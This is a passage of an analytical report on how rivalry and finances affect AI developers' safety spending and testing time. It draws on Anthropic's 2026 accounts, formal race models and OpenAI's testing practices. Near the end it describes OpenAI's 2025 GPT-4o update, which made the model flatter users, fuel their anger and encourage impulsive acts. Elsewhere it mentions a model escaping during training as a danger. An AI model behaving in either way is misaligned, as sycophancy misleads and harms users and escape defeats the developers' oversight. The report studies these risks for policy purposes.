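Rivals can also shrink the money left for safety by making a developer's inputs more expensive. Anthropic needed more compute in the third quarter than it had booked, and it bought the rest on short contracts, which at the time cost "significantly more" than its long ones. Short contracts made up about half of its $9.9 billion compute bill. Anthropic has not published the price difference. If it was 25 percent, the company paid about $1 billion more than it would have under long contracts, which is more than its operating loss for the quarter.

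Anthropic buys chips and cloud services from companies that make rival models. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026) reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly see Anthropic as a competitor and have been unwilling to provide all the capacity it needs, which raises its costs. Amazon and Google also have a reason to want Anthropic to succeed, because each owns a stake in it worth more than $100 billion. Competition doesn't explain all of the shortfall, since Anthropic also underestimated customer demand.

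Anthropic helps pay for a direct competitor. It has agreed to rent Nvidia chips from SpaceXAI, part of the company that now owns the frontier developer xAI, for about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. Anthropic's total compute bill in the third quarter was about $3.3 billion a month. OpenAI similarly depends on Microsoft. By Cape Fear Advisors' reading of the 2025 accounts, close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft.

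Developers also bid for the same researchers. In June 2025, Altman said that Meta had offered OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Very few people get offers like that, but competition for staff raises the cost of safety work as well as other work. A safety budget of $100 million would pay for 100 researchers at $1 million each, but only about 67 if rivals' offers pushed the cost to $1.5 million.

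Much of this pay is in shares, which makes the bidding easier to afford. Anthropic's adjusted and unadjusted results for the third quarter differ by about $3.1 billion, of which the donation program accounts for $2.0 billion. Most of the other $1.1 billion is probably stock pay. The company had about 5,300 employees, so this works out at roughly $200,000 each for three months. Existing shareholders bear that cost because their stakes shrink, and the company keeps its cash for other uses. This works only while investors value the shares highly, because staff would want more of their pay in cash if the price fell sharply.

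### Cash in the bank and bills to come

Anthropic can also draw on its savings. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). In November it sold shares to the public in the largest stock-market listing on record. The company received about $79.4 billion of the proceeds, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and raised another $26 billion privately from companies including Nvidia and Microsoft. These sums total about $237 billion, before subtracting what it has spent since September.

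The business also brings in more cash than its losses suggest. Its operations generated $6.6 billion over the first nine months of the year, partly because many of its costs were not in cash. So Anthropic could pay for a much larger safety program without selling anything more. If it had no other use for the $237 billion, it could spend an extra $5 billion a year on safety for 47 years.

But by November 2 Anthropic had promised to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. According to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*, $69.8 billion of this is due within twelve months of the end of September, and about $447.5 billion in total is due before the end of 2030. Anthropic's cash is more than three times the first year's payments. After that, the payments average about $116 billion a year through the end of 2030.

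If compute keeps taking 55 percent of revenue, Anthropic would need revenue of about $211 billion a year to cover annual bills of $116 billion. At the end of October, its sales were running at about $81 billion a year, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica*. Sales would have to grow to about 2.6 times that level, which is slow by Anthropic's standards but would be remarkable for almost any other company of its size. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and warns that Anthropic could struggle to pay if demand for its products is close to saturation.

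Anthropic can cancel some of the contracts. Either side can end the SpaceXAI deal on 90 days' notice once its initial periods end in January and March 2027. Anthropic can't cancel its largest commitments, with Broadcom, Google and Amazon, unless the other side fails to deliver or something similar goes wrong. Its income is much less certain, because customers who pay by usage provided 79 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many of them can cut back at any time.

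Anthropic's chip commitments put safety work at risk if sales disappoint. The company would still have to pay for the chips, so it would have to cut spending it hasn't committed to by contract, which includes safety staff and outside testing. It could also give up the option of holding back a model, because the payments, which average $5.8 billion a month in the first year, continue while the company delays a release to make it safer.

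The same contracts could also leave more compute for safety. If customers use less than Anthropic expects, it will have spare chips that it has to pay for anyway, and alignment researchers could run experiments on them at little extra cost. But the chips might instead go to capability researchers, who could use them to build a model that brings customers back.

After the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing". Amodei and the other founders have more freedom to act on this than most executives. They hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes, so new shareholders who want higher profits can't outvote them. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which means it has to balance shareholders' financial interests against its public mission. But shareholders can still sell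 their shares, and Anthropic may need to raise money again because it plans to spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Whether thinner profits make companies less safe

No one has enough data to test whether AI developers become less careful when they earn less, but other industries have longer records. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), the economist Nancy Rose used data on 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Rose found that airlines with lower profits went on to have more accidents and more of the lesser safety problems known as incidents. The link was strongest among the smaller carriers.

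Airlines are a useful comparison because their passengers, like buyers of AI, can't judge safety. A struggling airline can cut spending on maintenance or training long before anyone notices. Rose found a link between profits and safety even though airlines must meet detailed government standards. AI developers have far fewer binding rules, so the effect of low profits on them could be larger.

Rose measured profit, though, not the number of competitors. In 1978, the United States began letting airlines set their own fares and choose their own routes, which greatly increased competition. Accident rates kept falling over the next decade. Government oversight and better aircraft and training apparently improved safety more than the added competition harmed it. Something similar could happen in AI if developers get better at safety faster than rivalry reduces what they spend on it.

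Banking provides a different kind of evidence. Michael Keeley's *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990) attributes American banks' growing risk of failure to increased competition. For decades, laws had limited competition between banks, which made the right to run one valuable. Owners would lose that right if their bank failed, so they had a reason to be careful. When states relaxed the limits, new competition made the right less valuable, and owners had less to lose by taking risks. If a bank failed, government insurance would repay most depositors.

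To test this, Keeley compared large American banks in the 1970s and 1980s. He measured each bank's market power by the value investors placed on its assets relative to their value in its accounts. Banks with more market power held more capital, the owners' own money that absorbs losses. They also paid less interest on large deposits that the government did not insure. These depositors would lose money if the bank failed, so their willingness to accept less interest suggests they thought these banks were safer.

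The same reasoning fits AI developers quite well. A company worth $2 trillion, as Anthropic was on its first day of trading, has a lot to lose from a disaster that destroys its reputation. A developer that is about to become uncompetitive has little to lose, and might release a model it has barely tested in the hope of catching up. In both cases, the owners can lose no more than their company is worth, even if the harm to everyone else is much greater. Anthropic has warned investors that catastrophic liabilities could exceed its insurance.

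John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló challenged this view of banking in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005). They pointed out that earlier models covered how banks compete for deposits but not how they compete to lend. In their model, borrowers choose how risky their projects are. When a bank with few competitors charges high interest, safe projects leave borrowers too little after repayment, so they choose riskier ones and more of them default. More competition lowers the interest rate, so borrowers choose safer projects and banks become less likely to fail.

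This theoretical result shows that competition can raise or lower risk, depending on who makes the risky choice. It does not show that Keeley's data were wrong. Lower interest also leaves a bank with less income to cover loans that go bad, so the bank may not become safer even when borrowers become more careful.

The closest AI counterpart to the borrower is a business that uses a model and decides how carefully to check its work. If competition halves the price, the business might pay a second model to review the first one's work, or it might run twice as many agents and check none of them. More importantly, some of the worst dangers, such as a model that escapes during training, depend on choices the developer makes before any customer is involved. For those dangers, Keeley's mechanism seems the better guide, and Rose's results suggest that the effect would be largest at developers that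 are already weak.

### Rich developers with poor grades

If a lack of money were the main reason companies neglect safety, the richest companies should be the most careful. Google and Meta can pay for AI out of their advertising businesses. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made an operating profit of about $112 billion in 2024, and Meta made about $69 billion, according to their annual reports. Anthropic spent about $8 billion more than it earned in revenue in 2025, and OpenAI's operating loss that year was more than twice as large.

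In the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, the two companies that were losing billions got better grades than the two that could most easily afford safety work. Anthropic and OpenAI both received a C+, while Google DeepMind received a C and Meta a D.

xAI is an even clearer case. It also received a D in December 2025, when it was still a separate company. SpaceX then bought it, and in June 2026 SpaceX raised $85.7 billion on the stock market. The index still found no sign of a real safety team there the next month, although the money to hire one was certainly available.

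These grades are a rough measure. The index gives credit for publishing safety policies and test results, so a company that does good work in private may score badly. It also covers only a handful of companies, which differ in many ways besides wealth. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company devoted to safe AI, which probably explains more of its grade than its finances do.

AI researchers at a wealthy company get only part of its resources. Google has to divide its chips between its own models, its other products and cloud customers, including Anthropic. TechCentral.ie notes that Google and Meta are spending so much on data centers that they too are looking for new capital. Still, they have far more money to draw on than their smaller rivals, so a lack of money doesn't easily explain Meta's low grade.

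The grades are evidence against the idea that more money alone would produce more safety. They are weaker evidence about what happens when a particular developer becomes poorer. Meta might do little for safety however much money it has, while Anthropic might do a lot when it has money and less when it doesn't. Rose could study such changes in airlines because they reported their profits and accidents for 30 years. Researchers would need several years of safety budgets to do the same for AI, and developers keep those budgets private.

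## How an added rival shifts resources from safety to speed

A developer with plenty of money may still neglect safety if spending on speed looks more worthwhile. Three formal models of AI races represent this choice and let the number of competitors vary. In most cases they cover, a new competitor raises the risk of disaster. The exceptions show which assumptions this result depends on.

### A race with one winner

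In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed ability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its ability minus *s*, so every precaution slows it down. The team with the highest score finishes first, and its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

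Three numbers describe the race:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *μ* is the highest ability a team can have. Each team's ability is a random number between 0 and *μ*. If *μ* is large, ability usually decides the race and skipping precautions helps little.
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

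Suppose that no team knows how able anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. To find *s*, consider a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*:

1. Its score rises by *ε*, which raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*.
2. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se*. The team gains *ε* × *se*/*μ*.
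3. The team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway. If it does win, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, by *ε*. The team loses *ε*/*n*.
4. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss. Setting *se*/*μ* equal to 1/*n* gives *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

If *μ*/(*en*) is more than 1, where *n* is the number of teams, the teams take every precaution. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*). When *μ* and *e* are both 1, the risk is 50 percent with two teams, 67 percent with three, 75 percent with four and 80 percent with five.

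Adding a team reduces what each team loses by cutting safety, while the gain stays the same. If two teams have both chosen a safety level of 0.5, a team that cuts its safety by 0.01 gains 0.005 and loses 0.005, so it has no reason to change its level. With five teams at the same level, the gain is still 0.005, but the loss is only 0.002, because each team has just a one-in-five chance of building the AI that fails. All five therefore keep cutting until they reach 0.2.

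The size of the effect depends on how much ability matters in the race (*μ*) and how much losing hurts (*e*). If *μ* is 5 and *e* is 0.5, as many as ten teams can race and all will still take every precaution, because ability matters enough, and losing hurts little enough, that a shortcut isn't worth the danger.

### When teams know how able they are

The result can reverse if each team knows its own ability but not its rivals'. A team with ability *x* then chooses safety of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), or complete safety if its ability is above *en* − *e* + 1. Weak teams take risks because they have little chance of winning otherwise, while strong teams are more careful because they expect to win and don't want to jeopardize that.

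The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to work out the risk of disaster when *μ* is 5 and *e* is 0.5.

| What each team knows | 2 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own ability | 3.0% | 1.3% | 17.4% |
| Everyone's ability | 9.7% | 21.9% | 37.6% |

In the middle row, the risk falls from 3.0 to 1.3 percent as the number of teams rises from two to five, even though teams are more reckless in the larger race. With two teams, only those with an ability below 1.5 take any risk, while with five, all those below 3 do. But the most able team always wins, so a disaster can happen only if every team is below the cutoff. The chance of that is 9 percent with two teams (0.3 × 0.3) and 7.8 percent with five (0.6⁵). The best of five such teams is also likely to be closer to the cutoff, where teams take little risk, so the winner's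 average risk in these cases is one-sixth, compared with one-third for two teams. Multiplying the chance that every team is below the cutoff by the winner's average risk gives 3.0 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent for five.

This benefit disappears by the time ten teams are racing, because the cutoff has risen to 5.5, above the highest possible ability, and every team takes risks. The benefit also requires ability to matter a lot. If *μ* is 1 instead of 5, five teams are more dangerous than two even when they know only their own ability (72 percent compared with 56 percent).

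When every team's ability is public, the most able team, with a lead of *Δ* over the runner-up, can choose safety of *Δ*/*e* without tempting the runner-up to overtake it by cutting safety. The lead usually shrinks as teams are added, averaging 1.67 with two teams, 0.83 with five and 0.45 with ten. The ten-team average is below the minimum lead of 0.5 that the winner needs to be completely safe.

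AI developers are probably closest to this last case. They can test a rival's model as soon as it goes on sale, but they know much less about unreleased models. Here too, a new developer that is far behind adds no pressure.

### Dividing a fixed pool among more companies

Unlike the teams in that model, the companies that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study have budgets. Spending on speed improves a company's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Spending on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival.

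A contest simpler than theirs shows why dividing a fixed pool among more companies shifts it towards speed. Suppose an industry has 100 units of resources, and a company's chance of winning is its share of everything spent on speed. If it wins, its chance of avoiding disaster is the share of its own budget that it spent on safety. It gets nothing if a rival wins. With *n* equal companies, each one then does best by spending (*n* − 1)/(2*n* − 1) of its budget on speed:

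- Two companies spend 33 of the 100 units on speed.
- Three companies spend 40.
- Four companies spend 43.

A company can raise its chance of winning only by lowering its rivals' chances, so a company with a 50% chance has less to gain than one with a 25% chance. The company with the lower chance also worries less about making its own AI dangerous, because it probably won't finish first.

Bueno de Mesquita's model also has a critical number of companies, above which a company that builds AGI can expect to lose rather than gain. Companies still race above that number. Suppose that AGI would earn the winner 100, and that a disaster would cost every company 100, whoever caused it. If the risk of disaster is 40 percent, winning is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100, or 20. If more rivals push the risk up to 60 percent, winning is worth −20, and every company would be better off if nobody built AGI.

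But suppose a rival builds it at the same 60 percent risk. The losing company then earns nothing if things go well and still loses 100 if they don't, for an average loss of 60. Winning is 40 better than losing, so the company has good reason to stay in the race. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that since a catastrophe would also hit companies outside the race, they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The researchers think this explains why some executives warn about catastrophe while spending billions on the technology that might cause it.

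The effect of giving each company more resources depends on the same critical number. Extra resources lower the risk of catastrophe below that number and raise the risk above it. If the AI industry has already passed that point, Google's and Meta's advertising income would not be expected to make the race safer.

### The price of one more month

Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* treats time as what developers give up for safety. It covers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety researchers learn more each month, so a slower race gives them longer to prepare for each new level of ability.

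Every developer in the model has its own chips and puts 5 percent of them into safety research. It chooses how many of the others to use for capability research and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any developer ruins all of them. Otherwise, each developer keeps a valuable business and one also wins a large commercial prize. Arriving early improves a developer's odds of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it.

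Gan then asks how high a developer's hurdle is, meaning how much danger one more month of delay must remove before the developer will accept it. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe. A cumulative hazard of 0.12, for example, means a probability of catastrophe of about 11 percent. A developer with a hurdle of 5 percent a month will accept another month of delay only if it reduces cumulative hazard by at least 0.05.

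The formula for the hurdle uses four quantities. *N* is the number of developers, and *r* is the monthly discount rate, or how much value money loses if it arrives a month later. *κ* measures how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning the prize. *π* is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain.

1. Suppose that a month's delay by every developer would remove an amount *V* of hazard. A single developer accounts for 1/*N* of the total, so if it delays alone, it removes only *V*/*N*.
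2. The developer gives up *r* because its income arrives a month later.
3. It also gives up part of its chance at the prize, which costs it *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N* when all the developers are level.
4. Delay is worthwhile if *V*/*N* is at least *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives a hurdle of *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

An added developer raises both parts of the hurdle. *Nr* grows because each developer takes into account a smaller fraction of the danger. The other part grows because each developer has one more rival to beat to the prize. The prize becomes a smaller share of the total as more developers join, so *π* falls, but *N* − 1 rises faster, so this part still grows.

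In Gan's main scenario, *r* is 0.25 percent and *κ* is 0.075. At that value of *κ*, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. *π* is 0.6 with two developers, 0.5 with three and 0.43 with four.

| Developers | *Nr* | *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* | Hurdle per month | Compute for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
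| 2 | 0.5% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 0.75% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

These probabilities follow from Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a three-company scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that those companies would put half their compute into capability research and chose *κ* to produce that result. The row for three developers is therefore assumed, and the other two rows show how the model responds when the number of developers changes.

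The developers' response depends heavily on *κ*, which measures how much a head start matters. If a head start matters half as much, three developers put only 8 percent of their compute into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 49 percent. In this scenario, making a head start matter less lowers that probability slightly more than removing one of the three developers would.

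In the model, the chips that developers move to speed come from customers, since the safety share stays at 5 percent, but safety researchers have less time. A year of safety research at this rate cuts the danger of every later AI model to about 36 percent of what it would otherwise have been. With two developers, researchers have 27.7 months, which is enough to cut the danger to about 9 percent of what it would have been without their work. With four developers, they have 14.6 months and cut it only to about 28 percent.

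In the row for four developers, capability research takes 95 percent of compute and safety takes 5 percent, leaving none to serve customers. Real developers need their customers' money to pay for chips, but developers in Gan's model earn nothing from serving customers along the way. If they could choose their own safety share, they would therefore move the chips that serve customers into safety. Gan fixed the share to prevent this, so the model can't be used to determine whether an added rival would reduce it.

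Gan also tested the two causes of racing separately. Without the prize contest, three developers would put 0.33 percent of their compute into capability research. If they competed for the prize but each counted all the danger from its own work, they would put in 3.1 percent. They would put in 50 percent only with both causes present, because a developer that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates will accept far more danger to win the prize.

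How much the contest matters depends on how dangerous the race is to begin with. When Gan starts from a 25 percent probability of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, the contest accounts for less than half of the extra risk from racing, averaged over the two possible orders of removing the causes. If the starting probability is below about 12 percent, developers would put more than half their compute into capability research even without a prize to win.

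### More developers, slower research

Gan's main scenario assumes that the industry's total danger at a given speed does not depend on the number of developers. Adding a fourth developer therefore makes each of the others responsible for a smaller share of that danger. This assumption makes incentives easier to isolate, but a new developer training its own powerful models would probably add to the total danger.

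Under the alternative assumption that every developer adds the same amount of danger, the hurdle no longer rises steadily. Using Gan's numbers, it is 7.5 percent a month with two developers, 8.3 with three, 8.0 with four and 7.5 with five. Adding a fourth or later developer leads each developer to do less capability research, because the prize becomes a smaller share of what they could all lose, while each developer's responsibility for the danger does not shrink.

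Total risk still rises in every case that Gan calculated, from one developer to five, because more developers could cause a catastrophe. A new rival can therefore make the world less safe without making any existing developer less careful. Armstrong's model can't show this, because it assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster.

The first few rivals also matter most. In Armstrong's basic example, the third team adds 17 percentage points of risk and the fifth adds 5. In Gan's main scenario, the third developer adds 22 points, the fourth adds 6 and the fifth adds none, because developers have already moved all their customers' chips into capability research. If the real industry works similarly, a sixth frontier developer would make little difference, and most of the pressure would already exist with three.

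### Whether one developer's caution makes a difference

A developer has a reason to be careful only if its own care reduces the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) studies a race in which a company's care has no such effect, and concludes that the competitors race no matter how bad the catastrophe would be. In the example with a 60 percent risk of disaster, raising each company's cost of disaster from 100 to 1,000 makes winning worth −560 and losing worth −600. Winning is still better by 40, because the company faces the same risk of disaster whether it wins or loses.

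This conclusion fails if slowing down lowers the risk. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can change speed at any moment and see each other's progress. Safety knowledge advances at a steady pace. Danger arises only when the leading company's technology gets ahead of that knowledge, and a disaster ends both companies' profits. The result depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead:

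- If the danger is low, both companies race.
- If it is moderate, they may both race or both keep pace with safety. Each outcome can last, because neither company gains by departing from it alone.
- If it is high, racing without end is no longer stable, because the leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival didn't.

In the middle case, racing can be only slightly better for a company than slowing down. In one example, a leader slows down until its rival catches up, and then both race. The leader earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. That small loss is enough to keep both companies racing, although both would earn more if they slowed down together.

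Fiercer competition can even make restraint easier in this model. If each company's progress takes more profit from the other, two companies that race side by side gain less from racing. When the danger is the same however far they get ahead, a lower level of danger than before is then enough for them to be able to agree on a slower pace.

Fudenberg and Koh always model two companies, so they don't show what a third would do. Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), gives a partial answer. It studies companies that can stop for good and can see immediately when a rival stops. In its model, there is a level of technology that neither of two companies will go beyond, and the argument extends to any number of companies. At that level, the last company still running would rather stop than continue alone. The second-to-last company knows this, so it can stop without fear that its rival will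 pull ahead, and the same reasoning applies to each company before it. However, if companies are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, they may race until a disaster is certain.

Armstrong and colleagues find that information about rivals makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh find that it makes restraint easier. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, so they can learn only how close their rivals are. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can respond to each other, so each knows that speeding up will provoke its rival and that stopping may persuade it to stop. AI developers release new models every few months and can respond to each other, but they can hide what they are training for some of that time. The longer they can hide it, the larger the lead a company can build before its rivals react, and the harder it is to keep to a slower pace.

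### When safety costs less speed

The three models that let the number of rivals vary all assume that more safety means less speed. Rinehart (2026) disputes this in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, arguing that the pressure to release new AI models has also given companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools.

Armstrong's model can show how much this would matter. Suppose each precaution improves performance enough to offset half of what it takes away, so that a unit of safety lowers a team's score by only half a unit. The gain from cutting safety is then half as large, and the formula becomes *s* = 2*μ*/(*en*). With *μ* and *e* equal to 1, the risk falls from 50 percent to zero for two teams, and from 80 to 60 percent for five. Adding rivals still raises the risk, but it takes more teams for any risk to appear.

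Rinehart's objection therefore weakens the result without overturning it. An added rival would have no effect only if safety work did not slow development. That may be true of some work, such as training a model to follow instructions, but it is unlikely to be true of monitoring that takes up scarce chips or of a two-week pause in training.

In the models, every developer also starts the race with the same resources and the same chance of success, whereas real newcomers are often smaller or further behind. None of the three models includes the fall in prices that a new rival can cause, so any resulting loss of profit would add to the effects they describe.

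### An experiment with pairs of players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race like this. They recruited participants online and analysed 2,888 choices by 338 of them. Each person played a company competing with one other company to develop a new technology.

In every round, both players chose to act Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward by one step, and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points in each round. Against a Safe rival, a player earned 2.4 points for acting Unsafe and 1 for acting Safe. Against an Unsafe rival, a player earned 2 points for acting Unsafe and 0.6 for acting Safe. After the fifth round, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending each time. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

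The winner could also suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. This risk rose with how often the winner had acted Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Players acted Unsafe 64 percent of the time in the group with the 10 percent maximum and 56 percent in each of the other two.

The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that people's general willingness to take risks would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction.

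The game's rules may partly explain why a 90 percent risk didn't deter people more. One Unsafe move was enough to win the prize against a rival who always acted Safe. In a game of the expected nine rounds, that move carried only a 10 percent risk of a setback, even in the most dangerous group.

The researchers then searched the data for other patterns, and the clearest was that players followed their rivals. If the rival had acted Unsafe in the previous round, the odds that a player would do the same were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on which other factors the analysis included. For a player who would otherwise have had a 50 percent chance of acting Unsafe, this raises the chance to about 65 to 70 percent.

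That figure may overstate how much players influenced each other, because some pairs acted Unsafe more than others throughout the game. In a separate analysis that allowed for these differences, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and chance could more easily explain the result.

The evidence that falling behind makes people act less safely is weaker still, and the paper's title overstates the results. When both players had just acted Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of acting Unsafe by 34 percent in one version of the analysis. In another version, the increase was 27 percent and not statistically significant. Among players who had just acted Unsafe, the pattern disappeared or reversed, so that those in front were slightly more likely to act Unsafe again.

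Fernández Domingos and Han point out that these later findings are associations and don't establish what caused the players' choices. In their game, an Unsafe player also risked only their own earnings, while the models of the AI race are mostly about a disaster that hurts everyone. Because every player had exactly one rival, the experiment can't show what happens when another joins. Games with three or four players, in which one player's setback wiped out everybody's earnings, would test the models more directly.

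## How rival releases affect testing time and safety promises

The race models represent a developer's caution as a single number, such as a safety level or a share of compute. At a real company, much of that caution depends on how much time is available before release. A developer that finishes training a model on March 1 and plans to release it on May 1 has 61 days for all tests, repairs and approvals. It can hire more testers, but it can only get more time by delaying the release.

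### From the end of training to release

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI described how it checks a new version of the model behind ChatGPT:

1. Automated tests measure skills such as mathematics and coding, as well as the model's personality.
2. Experts inside the company talk to the model at length, looking for problems that the automated tests missed.
3. Safety tests check mainly whether a malicious user could get harmful help, and a bad result can block the release. For a model that may be at the frontier, testers also measure whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and people inside and outside the company try to break its safeguards.
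4. A small number of users try the new version, and the company compares their reactions with those to the old one.

The *Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI adopted in April 2025 adds more safety steps for the most dangerous abilities. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers, and an internal committee reviews the results. If the committee wants more evidence, it can ask for slower "deep dives", such as attacks by human experts, tests by outside organizations or biology lab experiments. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, the committee also judges whether the safeguards are good enough. The company's leaders make the final decision.

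Money can speed up automated tests, because more chips can run more of them at once, but it speeds up laboratory work much less. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to learn how much its models could help someone make a biological weapon, but the results were ambiguous. Anthropic (2026) explained that this was partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

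Each week of testing also costs a developer sales, and a rival's launch can raise that cost. Suppose a developer earns $100 million a week from its current model, the best on the market, and expects to earn $120 million a week from the next one. Another week of testing costs it $20 million in lost sales. Then a rival releases a better model. The developer's sales fall to $80 million a week, and it expects its own new model to bring them back to $115 million. A week of testing now costs $35 million, although the tests are as useful as before. A rival's launch can also lower the cost, if the rival's model is so good that the developer's new one would win back few customers.

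### Six months, three weeks or a few days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to examine OpenAI's new o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4 two years earlier. People involved in the testing described it as less thorough than before and short of resources, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The newspaper's sources said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

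Long tests can find problems that short ones miss. Testers discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only two months into their work, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*.

Some testers had more than a few days with o3. Architecture & Governance's *Safety Versus Profits* reports that METR received the model three weeks before its release. But METR had more time with OpenAI's earlier models and could not see o3's internal reasoning. According to CNBC's *AI research takes a backseat to profits as Silicon Valley prioritizes products* (2025), METR warned that the limits of its evaluation "prevent us from making robust capability assessments".

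Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told CNBC that testing took less time because the company had become better and more efficient at it. A spokesperson added that OpenAI had given safety testing more computing infrastructure, more staff and more money for outside experts.

Automated tests may explain part of the drop in OpenAI's testing time from months to days, because GPT-4 is an awkward baseline. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and testers had to invent many of their methods as they went along. By 2025 they had automated tests ready to run, and OpenAI also had several close rivals. Either change could have shortened testing, and the drop alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

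Developers also release models more often now, and each differs less from the last. A developer that releases twelve models a year and tests each for two weeks does 24 weeks of testing in total. That is nearly as much as if it released one model a year and tested it for 26 weeks, but each model gets less than a tenth of the time. Two weeks may be enough if each model differs little from one that the developer has already tested.

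Efficiency is a weaker explanation for the tests that OpenAI left out. Testers can train a special version of a model on, for example, biological data to find out what a determined attacker could do with the model. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. If OpenAI had only become faster at testing, it could have run the same test on its newer models. Heidecke replied that OpenAI had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and the company pointed out that no common standard requires this kind of test.

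A developer may also have good reasons to test less often. In 2024, Anthropic raised the maximum interval between full rounds of its dangerous-capability tests from three months to six. It said the old schedule had made teams favor frequent tests over more comprehensive ones. One round had finished three days late, and Anthropic judged that the delay had improved the results. If three extra days can noticeably improve results, a testing period of only a few days is probably too short for difficult work.

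Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model what happens when testing is weak. Suppose that a model's ability is a distance *d* past a danger threshold and that tests have the same sensitivity, *k*, at every level of ability. The chance that the tests reveal the crossing is then 1 − e^(−*kd*), where e is about 2.72. If *k* is 1, the chance reaches 90 percent when the model is 2.3 units past the threshold. If halving a developer's testing halves *k*, the model has to be 4.6 units past the threshold for the same chance. Bova and colleagues warn that competition can leave too few resources for testing or keep people from acting on what good tests reveal.

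### Testing a model before it is finished

A developer can save weeks by starting its tests before training ends. Suppose training ends on day 30 and the tests take 20 days. A developer that tests the finished model can release it on day 50. If it tests the version from day 15 instead, it can release the model on day 35, but nobody will have tested the effects of the last 15 days of training.

OpenAI similarly tested earlier versions of o1, a model it released in 2024, for dangerous abilities but did not run those tests on the final version, CNBC found in the model's documentation. A former technical employee told the Financial Times that testing earlier versions was bad practice. Heidecke replied that the tested versions were nearly final, and that the later changes were too small to cause a significant jump in intelligence or reasoning. He accepted that OpenAI could have explained the difference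 more clearly. OpenAI could settle whether the changes mattered by running the same tests on both versions and publishing the results.

Heidecke's reply is about what a model can do. Small changes can have a much larger effect on how it behaves, as OpenAI learned after it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. The update made the model flatter users, fuel their anger and encourage them to act on impulse. It combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

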